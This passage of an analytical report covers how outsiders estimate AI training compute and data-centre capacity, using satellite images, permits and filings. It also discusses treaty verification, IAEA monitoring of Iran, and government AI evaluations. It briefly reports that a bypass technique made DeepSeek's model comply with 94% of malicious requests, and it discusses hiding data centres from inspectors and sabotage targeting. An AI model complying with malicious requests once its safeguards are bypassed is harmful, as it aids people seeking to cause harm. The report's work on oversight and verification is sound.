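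Estimates like these also help outsiders check whether a company has declared everything it should. In this case the companies hold most of the missing evidence, since they know their own totals or could easily work them out. A Confident estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ would be good grounds for asking why a model was not on the European list, but a Speculative estimate would justify only writing to the company.

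### GPT-5 and the case against counting

Each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that would have meant about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5 in pretraining alone. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5, released the month before, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had not published a figure for either model, so Epoch was comparing two estimates.

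*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch, 2025) attributes the reduction to a change in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. The model first learns to predict text (pretraining). The developer then improves it for particular uses (post-training), increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at many tasks. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

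In Epoch's example, a company could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. These figures are loose, since Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and a footnote to the same article suggests that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. Epoch thinks OpenAI could not have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 without more time, data and experiments than it had.

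The finding complicates using training compute to decide which models need watching, because the better model came from the smaller run. Epoch notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also came from relatively small runs, using less than three times GPT-4's compute. If they had kept pace with the largest runs, which grew fivefold a year, they would have used more than 50 times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its best rivals.

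A figure for the final training run also leaves out much of what companies do with their chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Epoch reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If a company uses a large model to write the training material for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Epoch raises this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

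Still, compute predicts performance well among models of similar design. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta trained a series of small ones with at most 10²² operations each. It used those and its older Llama 2 models to forecast the large model's score on a test of science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the large model used nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the biggest of the small ones. But all these models came from Meta and had much the same design, although the Llama 2 models had learned from different data. A regulator comparing models that different companies built a year or two apart can't count on that similarity.

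The shift to reinforcement learning is a weaker objection than it seems, because reinforcement learning also takes computing power and an analyst can add it to the total, as California's law explicitly does. When post-training took 1% of the compute, a developer could increase it tenfold and hardly change the total. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount as pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. This is likely right, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it without a figure for Astra.

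Training compute is therefore still useful for distinguishing models that used very different amounts of it. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs so much that only a few companies can attempt it, and a government with limited staff could reasonably start with those companies. But compute is a poor way to rank two models within a factor of ten of each other, as GPT-5 showed, and a fixed threshold will miss an unusually well-trained small model. Tests of what a model can do are better in both cases, but they can't be run until the model exists.

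Epoch began estimating more than individual training runs in September 2026, when it launched the AI Chip Users explorer. The explorer estimates how much computing capacity OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use for research, training and running their models. A company's total capacity does not show which model the chips trained, but it includes the experiments and reinforcement learning that an estimate for a single model may miss.

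## AI data centres seen from satellites and building permits

The chips that train and run AI models sit in data centres and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Rows of large fans remove this heat. The fans are usually outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, and Epoch AI counts them to help estimate a site's computing capacity. It announced its data centre tracker in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* in November 2025. A year later, the tracker covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electrical capacity for computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the tracker covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

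### Counting supercomputers from web pages

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built an earlier dataset from text for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They searched Google for phrases such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. They then used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the results by hand. They added entries from the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and from Epoch's list of AI models. The dataset covers about 500 systems, each of which, when it started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the largest system then in operation.

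The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Power needs and hardware costs roughly doubled each year. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing capacity in the dataset and China had 15%.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Their dataset included 43% of Meta's chips, none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese announcements often left out the type and number of chips, or gave one total for several sites. The dataset shows China's share doubling to about 40% by early 2022 and then falling, but Pilz and colleagues don't know whether that really happened. A comparison with a market research firm's estimate suggested that they had found about the same fraction of Chinese capacity as elsewhere, which makes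 their 15% figure for China's share more believable.

They also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had lost their content or started serving malware. Readers can ask for the method but can't reproduce that part of the work from the paper alone.

Their forecast for June 2026, a simple extension of the trends, was too low. It put the leading system at 300,000 chips and 600 megawatts. Epoch estimates that one site in Memphis had 440,000 chips that month and more than 900 megawatts for computing alone.

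### Finding a site and reading its permits

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. It learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, from the *New York Times*. Analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

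A data centre can look like a warehouse, so analysts look for cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting cooling fans requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which Epoch buys from suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus. Restrictions like those of 2026 could therefore affect its work on Gulf sites.

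Permits can reveal what is indoors or not yet built. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and size. It may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so backup capacity is a useful guide to peak power demand, but Epoch warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less than that.

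### From fans to chips

Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others to get total facility power, which includes the electricity used for cooling.

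If the number of chips is unknown, Epoch estimates it from the IT power:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and other parts in the same machine as the AI chips. The IT overhead, 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those machines. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It assumes that each megawatt of IT power costs $26 million for computing equipment and $12 million for construction and land.

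### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, began as a warehouse of a million square feet. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells much of its data, dates the warehouse's purchase to 7 March 2025 in *xAI's Colossus 2*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing next door to a week earlier, so one of the dates may be slightly off. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on 22 August. Epoch counted 121 on 8 September and estimated that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each.

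| Date | What Epoch saw | IT power | Computing, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | Gas turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of large dry coolers nearly complete | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, another half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The figures in the last two columns come mainly from the company. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX filed a prospectus, known as an S-1, that described a first group of 110,000 processors using 210 megawatts and another 110,000 using 220. It then planned at least 220,000 more, using over 400 megawatts. Epoch takes these as the power of the servers, and adding 14% for other computing equipment gives its published figure:

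(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 megawatts

Epoch AI used the pictures to help date each stage and check that the site could support what the company described. In June, the cooling equipment looked sufficient for about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines for about 900. Epoch AI treats both estimates as confirmation, which is reasonable given how rough they are. But they are 10% and 5% below the published figure of 946 megawatts, so the pictures alone wouldn't have produced that figure. The dates are also approximate, and the second group of processors could have started up at any time in the twelve weeks between the January and April entries.

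Each of the 440,000 chips can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, against 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for an H100:

440,000 × 5 ÷ 1.979 = 1.11 million H100-equivalents

Without the filing, an analyst would have started from the cooling. The filing implies about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power, so 850 megawatts would support about 395,000 chips, or a million H100-equivalents. That is only 10% lower than the estimate based on the filing, but it assumes the analyst knew which chips were inside.

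At $38 million a megawatt, Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 megawatts in November, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at 1,037. But Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than New Carlisle because its Nvidia chips do more computation per megawatt.

### How the estimates have held up

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch published a satellite image suggesting that the site had cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. A later xAI filing supported Epoch. The site's first two groups of processors together used 430 megawatts, and Epoch's images suggest that the second group was not yet running in January. The site would have needed only about 335 megawatts that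 month, including cooling.

Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2 was also too optimistic. When the tracker launched, Epoch expected the site to pass one gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026. According to its later figures, the site had about 690 megawatts in April and passed one gigawatt by mid-June.

The best match between the cooling model and a public document comes from a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard conversions. Where Epoch AI had another reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, so these results partly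 measure how well it fitted the model to known cases.

The estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was worse. Analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was absurdly high for a building of that size. They might have missed it if the estimate had been only 50% too high.

Epoch now says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site it estimates at 500 megawatts, that means a range of roughly 360 to 700 megawatts. Its ranking of the largest sites is therefore less certain than it looks from the individual figures, although filings and permits narrow the range for some sites. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

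Utility records offer a check on power estimates for the older Colossus 1, also in Memphis. Pilz and colleagues estimated its power at about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and their formula gives 313 megawatts for 200,000 H100s. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, a document from the city's utility in May 2025 showed 150 megawatts of grid power already supplied and a request for another 150. The total closely matches the estimate, though a request for power doesn't prove that a site will use it.

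Researchers outside Epoch used satellite data to test whether Colossus 2's power plant was running. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. Its pixels are about two kilometres by four and a half, too large to show a turbine. The researchers rotated the images so that the wind pointed the same way in each, averaged two weeks of them to bring out a faint plume, and subtracted the pollution pattern from before the turbines arrived. They compared their method with chimney monitors at seven other power plants, found that its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78, and corrected for that.

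Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, about two months after Epoch thought the first processors had started. From March 2026 the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the rate expected from its permit. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that some turbines stood idle, something a photograph could not have shown. But they could not have detected the plant's emissions if it had met its permit's limits, so their method works only for power plants with high emissions.

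The same plant shows that a permit can be a poor guide to what is on a site. In March 2026 the Mississippi regulator approved 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. By August the company had 69 turbines on the site, with a total capacity of 1,771 megawatts, and most were temporary units without those controls.

Secondhand chip counts can also mislead. Gauld and colleagues repeat a figure of about 770,000 chips for Colossus 2. At just under a gigawatt, that would leave about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, well below the 1.9 kilowatts in the company's filing. The count may include chips at other sites.

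Epoch's cost estimates are less well supported than its power estimates. An early draft of SpaceX's filing said the company had built the first two groups at Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Epoch's standard construction figure is more than four times that. If the lower figure applied throughout, the whole site would have cost about $27 billion instead of $36 billion. But SpaceX removed the figure from the final version, and the figure may have excluded major items such as the gas turbines.

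### What the roof hides

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both co-authored the earlier dataset, argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Colossus 2 supports both views, because an estimate based on its cooling fans came within about 10% of the power figure, but the number of chips came from a company document.

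Epoch AI says that data centres draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, which for Colossus 2 would be about 570 to 760 megawatts. Nothing visible from outside shows whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

It is also often hard to tell who is using a data centre. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, but it knows this from business announcements. Epoch's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of a site that Google owns. Identifying users is harder still when a cloud company rents the same building to several AI developers under secret contracts.

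The cooling method also doesn't work for shared buildings. In Atlanta, xAI occupies part of another company's data centre, so the building's fans can't be attributed to xAI alone, according to notes on Globaia. The chip count there, about 12,400, came from papers that the company gave a local development agency and that *Business Insider* reported.

When a data centre is spread out, analysts have to decide which buildings to count as part of it. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, as a mix of weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary data-centre buildings. Epoch generally counts buildings less than ten kilometres apart as one site if they share an owner or operator. But developers have reportedly trained some models, including Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, across several distant sites, so the size of the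 largest site doesn't limit the size of the largest training run.

Some buildings also show few outward signs of their computing capacity. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and together they could hold a lot of computing capacity. Coverage outside the United States is thinner and depends more on inference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Inner Mongolia, but the only evidence that the site will grow to as many as 50 buildings is one unconfirmed report.

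### Checking a treaty on AI

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that six would use satellites to look for undeclared data centres.

They think satellites work well for spotting data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits into 2,000 square metres but usually needs large cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site a tenth of that size fits into a 12-metre container.

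The 10-megawatt limit is based on one test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Inspectors would also need to know how often such a program wrongly flags other buildings. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. They suggest infrared images, because a building full of chips that run day and night may stay at a nearly constant temperature.

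How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Scher and other colleagues drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach that:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40) = 2.5 million seconds

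A site with a tenth of the power that satellites can reliably detect could therefore break the agreement in a month. If the limit were 10²⁷, the same site would need about 80 years to exceed it, and even a site with 10,000 chips would need eight years. Satellite images could be much more useful for enforcing the higher limit, but better training methods may let developers get dangerous abilities from smaller runs.

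The draft treaty would use satellites to catch large differences between what a state declares and what it has built, and it would gather chips into sites that inspectors can enter. It also raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminium smelter, since smelters use about as much power as data centres and could be secretly converted into them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues likewise recommend combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

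Checking declarations is the more realistic use. An inspector who had only the June pictures of Colossus 2 would have estimated its power at between about 600 and 1,200 megawatts, allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4. That estimate would easily expose a state that had declared 100 megawatts, but it would not reveal 50,000 extra chips. A government that wanted to cheat could also keep secret the company filings and local permits that would help narrow the range.

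Proving that no secret site exists is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might be able to hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest a rough, though very high, upper limit on the size of any hidden site. Analysts can match most AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for worldwide.

### Does a public map help attackers?

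A saboteur or an enemy air force could use the tracker to choose a target. Epoch ranks sites by power and computing capacity, names their likely users and publishes close-up images that outline cooling units, generators and substations in colour. Damaging a substation could stop a data centre without anyone entering it.

Most of the locations were already public. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Google publishes a directory of its data centres and that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, offers an atlas of sites across the industry. A building that uses as much electricity as a city is also hard to hide from its neighbours. A state able to bomb a data centre can buy or take its own satellite images, so it gains little from Epoch's images.

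Someone with fewer resources, such as a lone attacker, might gain more from a free, labelled image. Epoch could remove the outlines around substations with very little loss to the public, because its power estimates rest mainly on cooling equipment, permits and chip counts. If it removed the locations or the images of the cooling equipment, readers would find it much harder to repeat its count.

Owners could also learn from publication what to hide. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors already, and data centres in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates often put their substations under a roof. Hiding the equipment for a gigawatt site would be expensive, and the heat would still have to leave the building. A government could hide a 10-megawatt site much more easily.

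## What state agencies have published themselves

Epoch AI can count the fans on a data centre's roof but can't go inside, whereas IAEA inspectors can enter the nuclear plants that states declare. For years the IAEA published much of what its inspectors found in Iran. Those publications are the best evidence for the view that private monitoring becomes unnecessary once an official agency exists.

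### What inspectors counted in Iran

Every three months the IAEA's director general reports on Iran to the agency's board and to the UN Security Council. The reports are marked "For official use only", but news agencies usually see them at once and the board tends to release them within a week or two. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, became public on 11 June. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, based on a companion report about undeclared nuclear material, and Israel attacked Iran on 13 June.

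The agency gave the date of every check. Its inspectors were at Natanz on 27 May, when 82 cascades (chains of linked centrifuges) were enriching uranium in the main plant. The next day, at Fordow, they verified that up to 350 advanced centrifuges were producing uranium enriched to 60%. DW (2025) reported that Iran's stock of this material had grown by 133.8 kilograms since February, to 408.6 kilograms.

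Some of the figures can be tested against each other. The IAEA wrote that Fordow was making more than 34 kilograms of 60% uranium a month. It also reported that the plant had produced 166.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level between 8 February and 16 May. About 67% of the gas's weight is uranium, and the period lasted 3.2 months:

166.6 × 0.67 ÷ 3.2 = 35 kilograms a month

The two figures agree. But readers still had to take the 166.6 kilograms on trust, because no outsider could weigh the cylinders.

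There were good reasons to trust the IAEA's reporting on Iran. Its inspectors had a legal right to be in Iran, and the agency separated what they had measured from what Iran had estimated. It later put the stock of 60% uranium on the day of the first attack at 440.9 kilograms, of which it said it had verified 432.9. Iran could also reply on the record. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) refers to a note of Iran's objections that circulated as an official IAEA document.

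Iran's acceptance of the count is even more persuasive. Its atomic energy organisation accused the IAEA of relying on unverified open sources and information from other parties, yet said that the agency was fully monitoring the 60% stockpile. Britain, France, Germany and the United States praise the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), but this is weaker evidence because they were pressing the case against Iran.

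Private analysts built on these figures. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, used Iran's uranium stocks and centrifuge capacity to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could make, taking 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb. A simpler calculation gives an upper limit for the 60% stock alone:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 294 kilograms at 90%

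That would be enough for 11 bombs, or somewhat fewer after losses during enrichment. In 2003 Albright and Hinderstein had to estimate the number of centrifuges at Natanz from its floor area, but nobody needed such estimates once inspectors were counting the machines. No donor could have paid for a substitute, because the inspectors' work depended on access. The IAEA put the cost of the extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from contributions outside its regular budget.

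The IAEA's knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme was incomplete before the war. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the agency warned that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not recover that information. It used commercial satellite images to judge whether Iran's heavy-water plant was still running.

### After the inspectors left

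The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw its staff. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published a year after the attacks, shows how much the agency could no longer report.

| Subject | Report of 31 May 2025 | Report of 4 June 2026 |
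|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025 | No current figure |
| Fordow | Inspected on 28 May 2025 | No access |
| Main plant at Natanz | 82 cascades running on 27 May 2025 | No access, but satellite images showed damaged entrance buildings |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access since February 2021 |

Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported that IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2025 they had missed five months of checks in Iran. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about declared material at the bombed sites. Inspectors normally use seals and cameras to show that nothing has moved between visits. If there were a gap in that record,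 they would have to count everything again and try to work out what had happened in the meantime. The IAEA (2026) warned in February that the longer the gap lasted, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about the material.

The IAEA (2025) said its updates during the June 2025 attacks on Iran relied on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to go in, and Iran refused. The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. In October Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council that monitoring from outside could not replace access, the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported.

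The agency also published less about what it saw than private groups did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) complained that the agency's June report listed damaged sites without describing the damage, left out sites linked to weapons work and gave less detail about the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews. The complaint about the damage is fair, since anyone could buy pictures of it. The agency had more reason to be cautious about where the uranium might be, because it could not check and a list of likely hiding places might guide the next air strike, but that doesn't explain why Grossi told journalists more than the report contained.

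Publication still helps outsiders correct mistakes. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that IAEA staff had visited Iran only once since the 2025 strikes, in September 2026, but the agency's June report describes an earlier inspection at the Bushehr power station on 1–3 June.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against and can veto any action there, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged a response unlikely. In November the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published what it said was the full text, stressed that this did not prove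 any diversion.

The IAEA therefore replaced private estimates of Iran's stockpile only for as long as Iran cooperated.

### Foreign news, until the end of 2013

The IAEA lost its access because of a war and Iran's refusal, but the CIA chose to end a public service.

From 1974, American intelligence let the public read some of the foreign news that the CIA collected and translated. World News Connection, run by the Commerce Department's National Technical Information Service, began selling subscriptions to this material in 1995. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), it carried newspaper articles, broadcasts, conference proceedings and unclassified technical reports, generally within 72 hours of their first appearance. Subscribers got less than officials did, because most publishers had to sign a royalty agreement before the service could sell their work.

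The service closed on 31 December 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014) recounts a CIA spokesman's explanation that the feed's technology was outdated and would cost too much to replace, and that people could now find foreign sources and machine translation online. The federation, whose writer used the service almost every day, had argued that supplying the existing feed cost intelligence agencies next to nothing. These claims could both be true, since the CIA meant the price of a new system. The Commerce Department also had to negotiate contracts with publishers, though it had already done most of that work.

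Machine translation doesn't help an analyst choose which provincial newspaper to read, or preserve a radio broadcast that nobody recorded, though it is a better excuse today than it was in 2013. Gary Sick, who worked in the White House during the Iranian revolution, wrote in 1999 that he had often found the translations more helpful than classified material.

In 1992 J. Niles Riddel, deputy director of the translation service, said that its government customers strongly supported public access because they valued the work of outside scholars who used it. The CIA evidently came to think this benefit was not worth the trouble. It also withheld unclassified analysis by its own open-source staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Missing the Open Source Center / World News Connection* (2014). The Federation's *Orgs Ask DNI to Preserve Access to World News Connection* reports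 that in December 2013 a coalition of groups asked for the publication of all such analysis that was free of copyright.

Researchers can still use the old material. The Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection* (2024) describes an archive of 856,013 items from 1995 to 2013, offered by a private company, East View. The federation's writer was referred to BBC Monitoring for new translations.

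### Outside analysts with government backing

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, has published unclassified studies by universities and think tanks on a public website called Tearline. The site is named after the line in a classified report below which the text is safe to share more widely.

In May 2018, NGA also announced a research partnership with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that studies North Korea. Ulrich and colleagues attribute the partnership partly to the intelligence agencies' aim of being more open with the public. They also note that licences sometimes stop private groups from publishing commercial images, and that many groups have very little money. An agency that buys images in bulk is well placed to help with both.

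Outsiders can check such work, but a government that supplies the pictures can influence which places the analysts study. For instance, it has little reason to sponsor a study of its own bombing errors.

The State Department launched the Conflict Observatory in May 2022 to document possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine, and later extended it to Sudan. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab did much of the work, combining satellite images with social media posts and other public material. In February 2023 the lab identified 43 facilities where Russia had held at least 6,000 Ukrainian children. The following month the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Putin over the deportation of children, though the timing doesn't prove that the court relied on the lab's findings.

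The Trump administration ended the lab's funding in early 2025 during its wider cuts to foreign aid. After members of Congress raised concerns about the evidence on the missing children, the department briefly restored some money so that the data could be transferred to European police. The lab continued with private donations, and that October it used satellite images to report mass killings in El Fasher, Sudan.

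A government had paid for checkable evidence on a scale few donors would have matched, then stopped while both wars continued. The analysts could carry on because the state did not own their methods or most of their sources.

### What AI companies tell governments

The United States briefly tried to collect the facts that Epoch AI has to estimate. President Biden's 2023 order covered the largest training runs, how companies protected the resulting models, and how those models had performed in safety tests. It used the Defense Production Act, which restricts the release of confidential business information, so officials would have learned a lot but the public might have seen only summaries. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The public lost little evidence as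 a result, because the government had never intended to publish the reports.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, while protecting trade secrets. The rules for such models took effect in August 2025, but no list seems to have appeared that year. The list need not include training compute, so anyone looking for models wrongly left off it would still need an independent estimate.

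Britain's AI Security Institute has published more about what the models can do. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The models it tested in 2025 completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. The institute mostly described trends across the field without saying which model got which score. This may help it keep the companies' cooperation, but it prevents readers from using the results to check a particular company's claims.

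The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation named the developers when it evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025. It compared them with American models on 19 tests. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center later evaluated a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

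The DeepSeek evaluation is unusually good public evidence because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and rerun the tests that are public. Its selection of models is less reassuring, because an American agency was comparing a rival country's products with those of its own industry, and the commerce secretary presented the results as a triumph for American AI. An independent group repeating the work could choose different tests and look just as hard for faults in the American models.

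On AI, official testers mostly complement private groups. They can get early access to a model and handle dangerous material, such as tests involving biological weapons, that they have good reason not to publish. But neither their tests nor the planned American reports have replaced Epoch's public estimates of training compute.

### When an agency is the customer

Governments also buy this work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists technical consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026 and consultations for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025. The British department sought outside advice even though its AI Security Institute has specialists of its own. The list may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, and it doesn't include what either body asked for. It therefore can't show whether the officials lacked the expertise or found it cheaper to hire outside help.

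Analysis that state agencies buy is not always made public. Epoch prefers projects whose results it can publish, but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It asks for full editorial independence over anything publishable, which protects published findings, but not confidential advice, from pressure by customers. By contrast, in 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a "data insight" on generations of AI chips from Epoch, which normally posts these short articles on its website.

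A confidential contract can still help the public indirectly. Epoch aims to charge customers at least as much as industry consultants would, and it uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research.

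## Who pays, and whether the work stays with donors

Epoch AI doesn't publish what its customers pay, but it lists every gift of $70,000 or more. Nine of those gifts, worth a combined $47.8 million, came from Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The other gifts with stated amounts total $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the disclosed gift money.

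The nuclear groups have a wider range of donors, but they still suffered when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. It had supplied about a third of all private giving in their field.

### Epoch's gifts

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | None |
| 2023 | $7.11 million | $0.10 million |
| 2024 | $4.13 million | $0.08 million |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $1.39 million |
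| 2026, to October | $26.07 million | $0.65 million |

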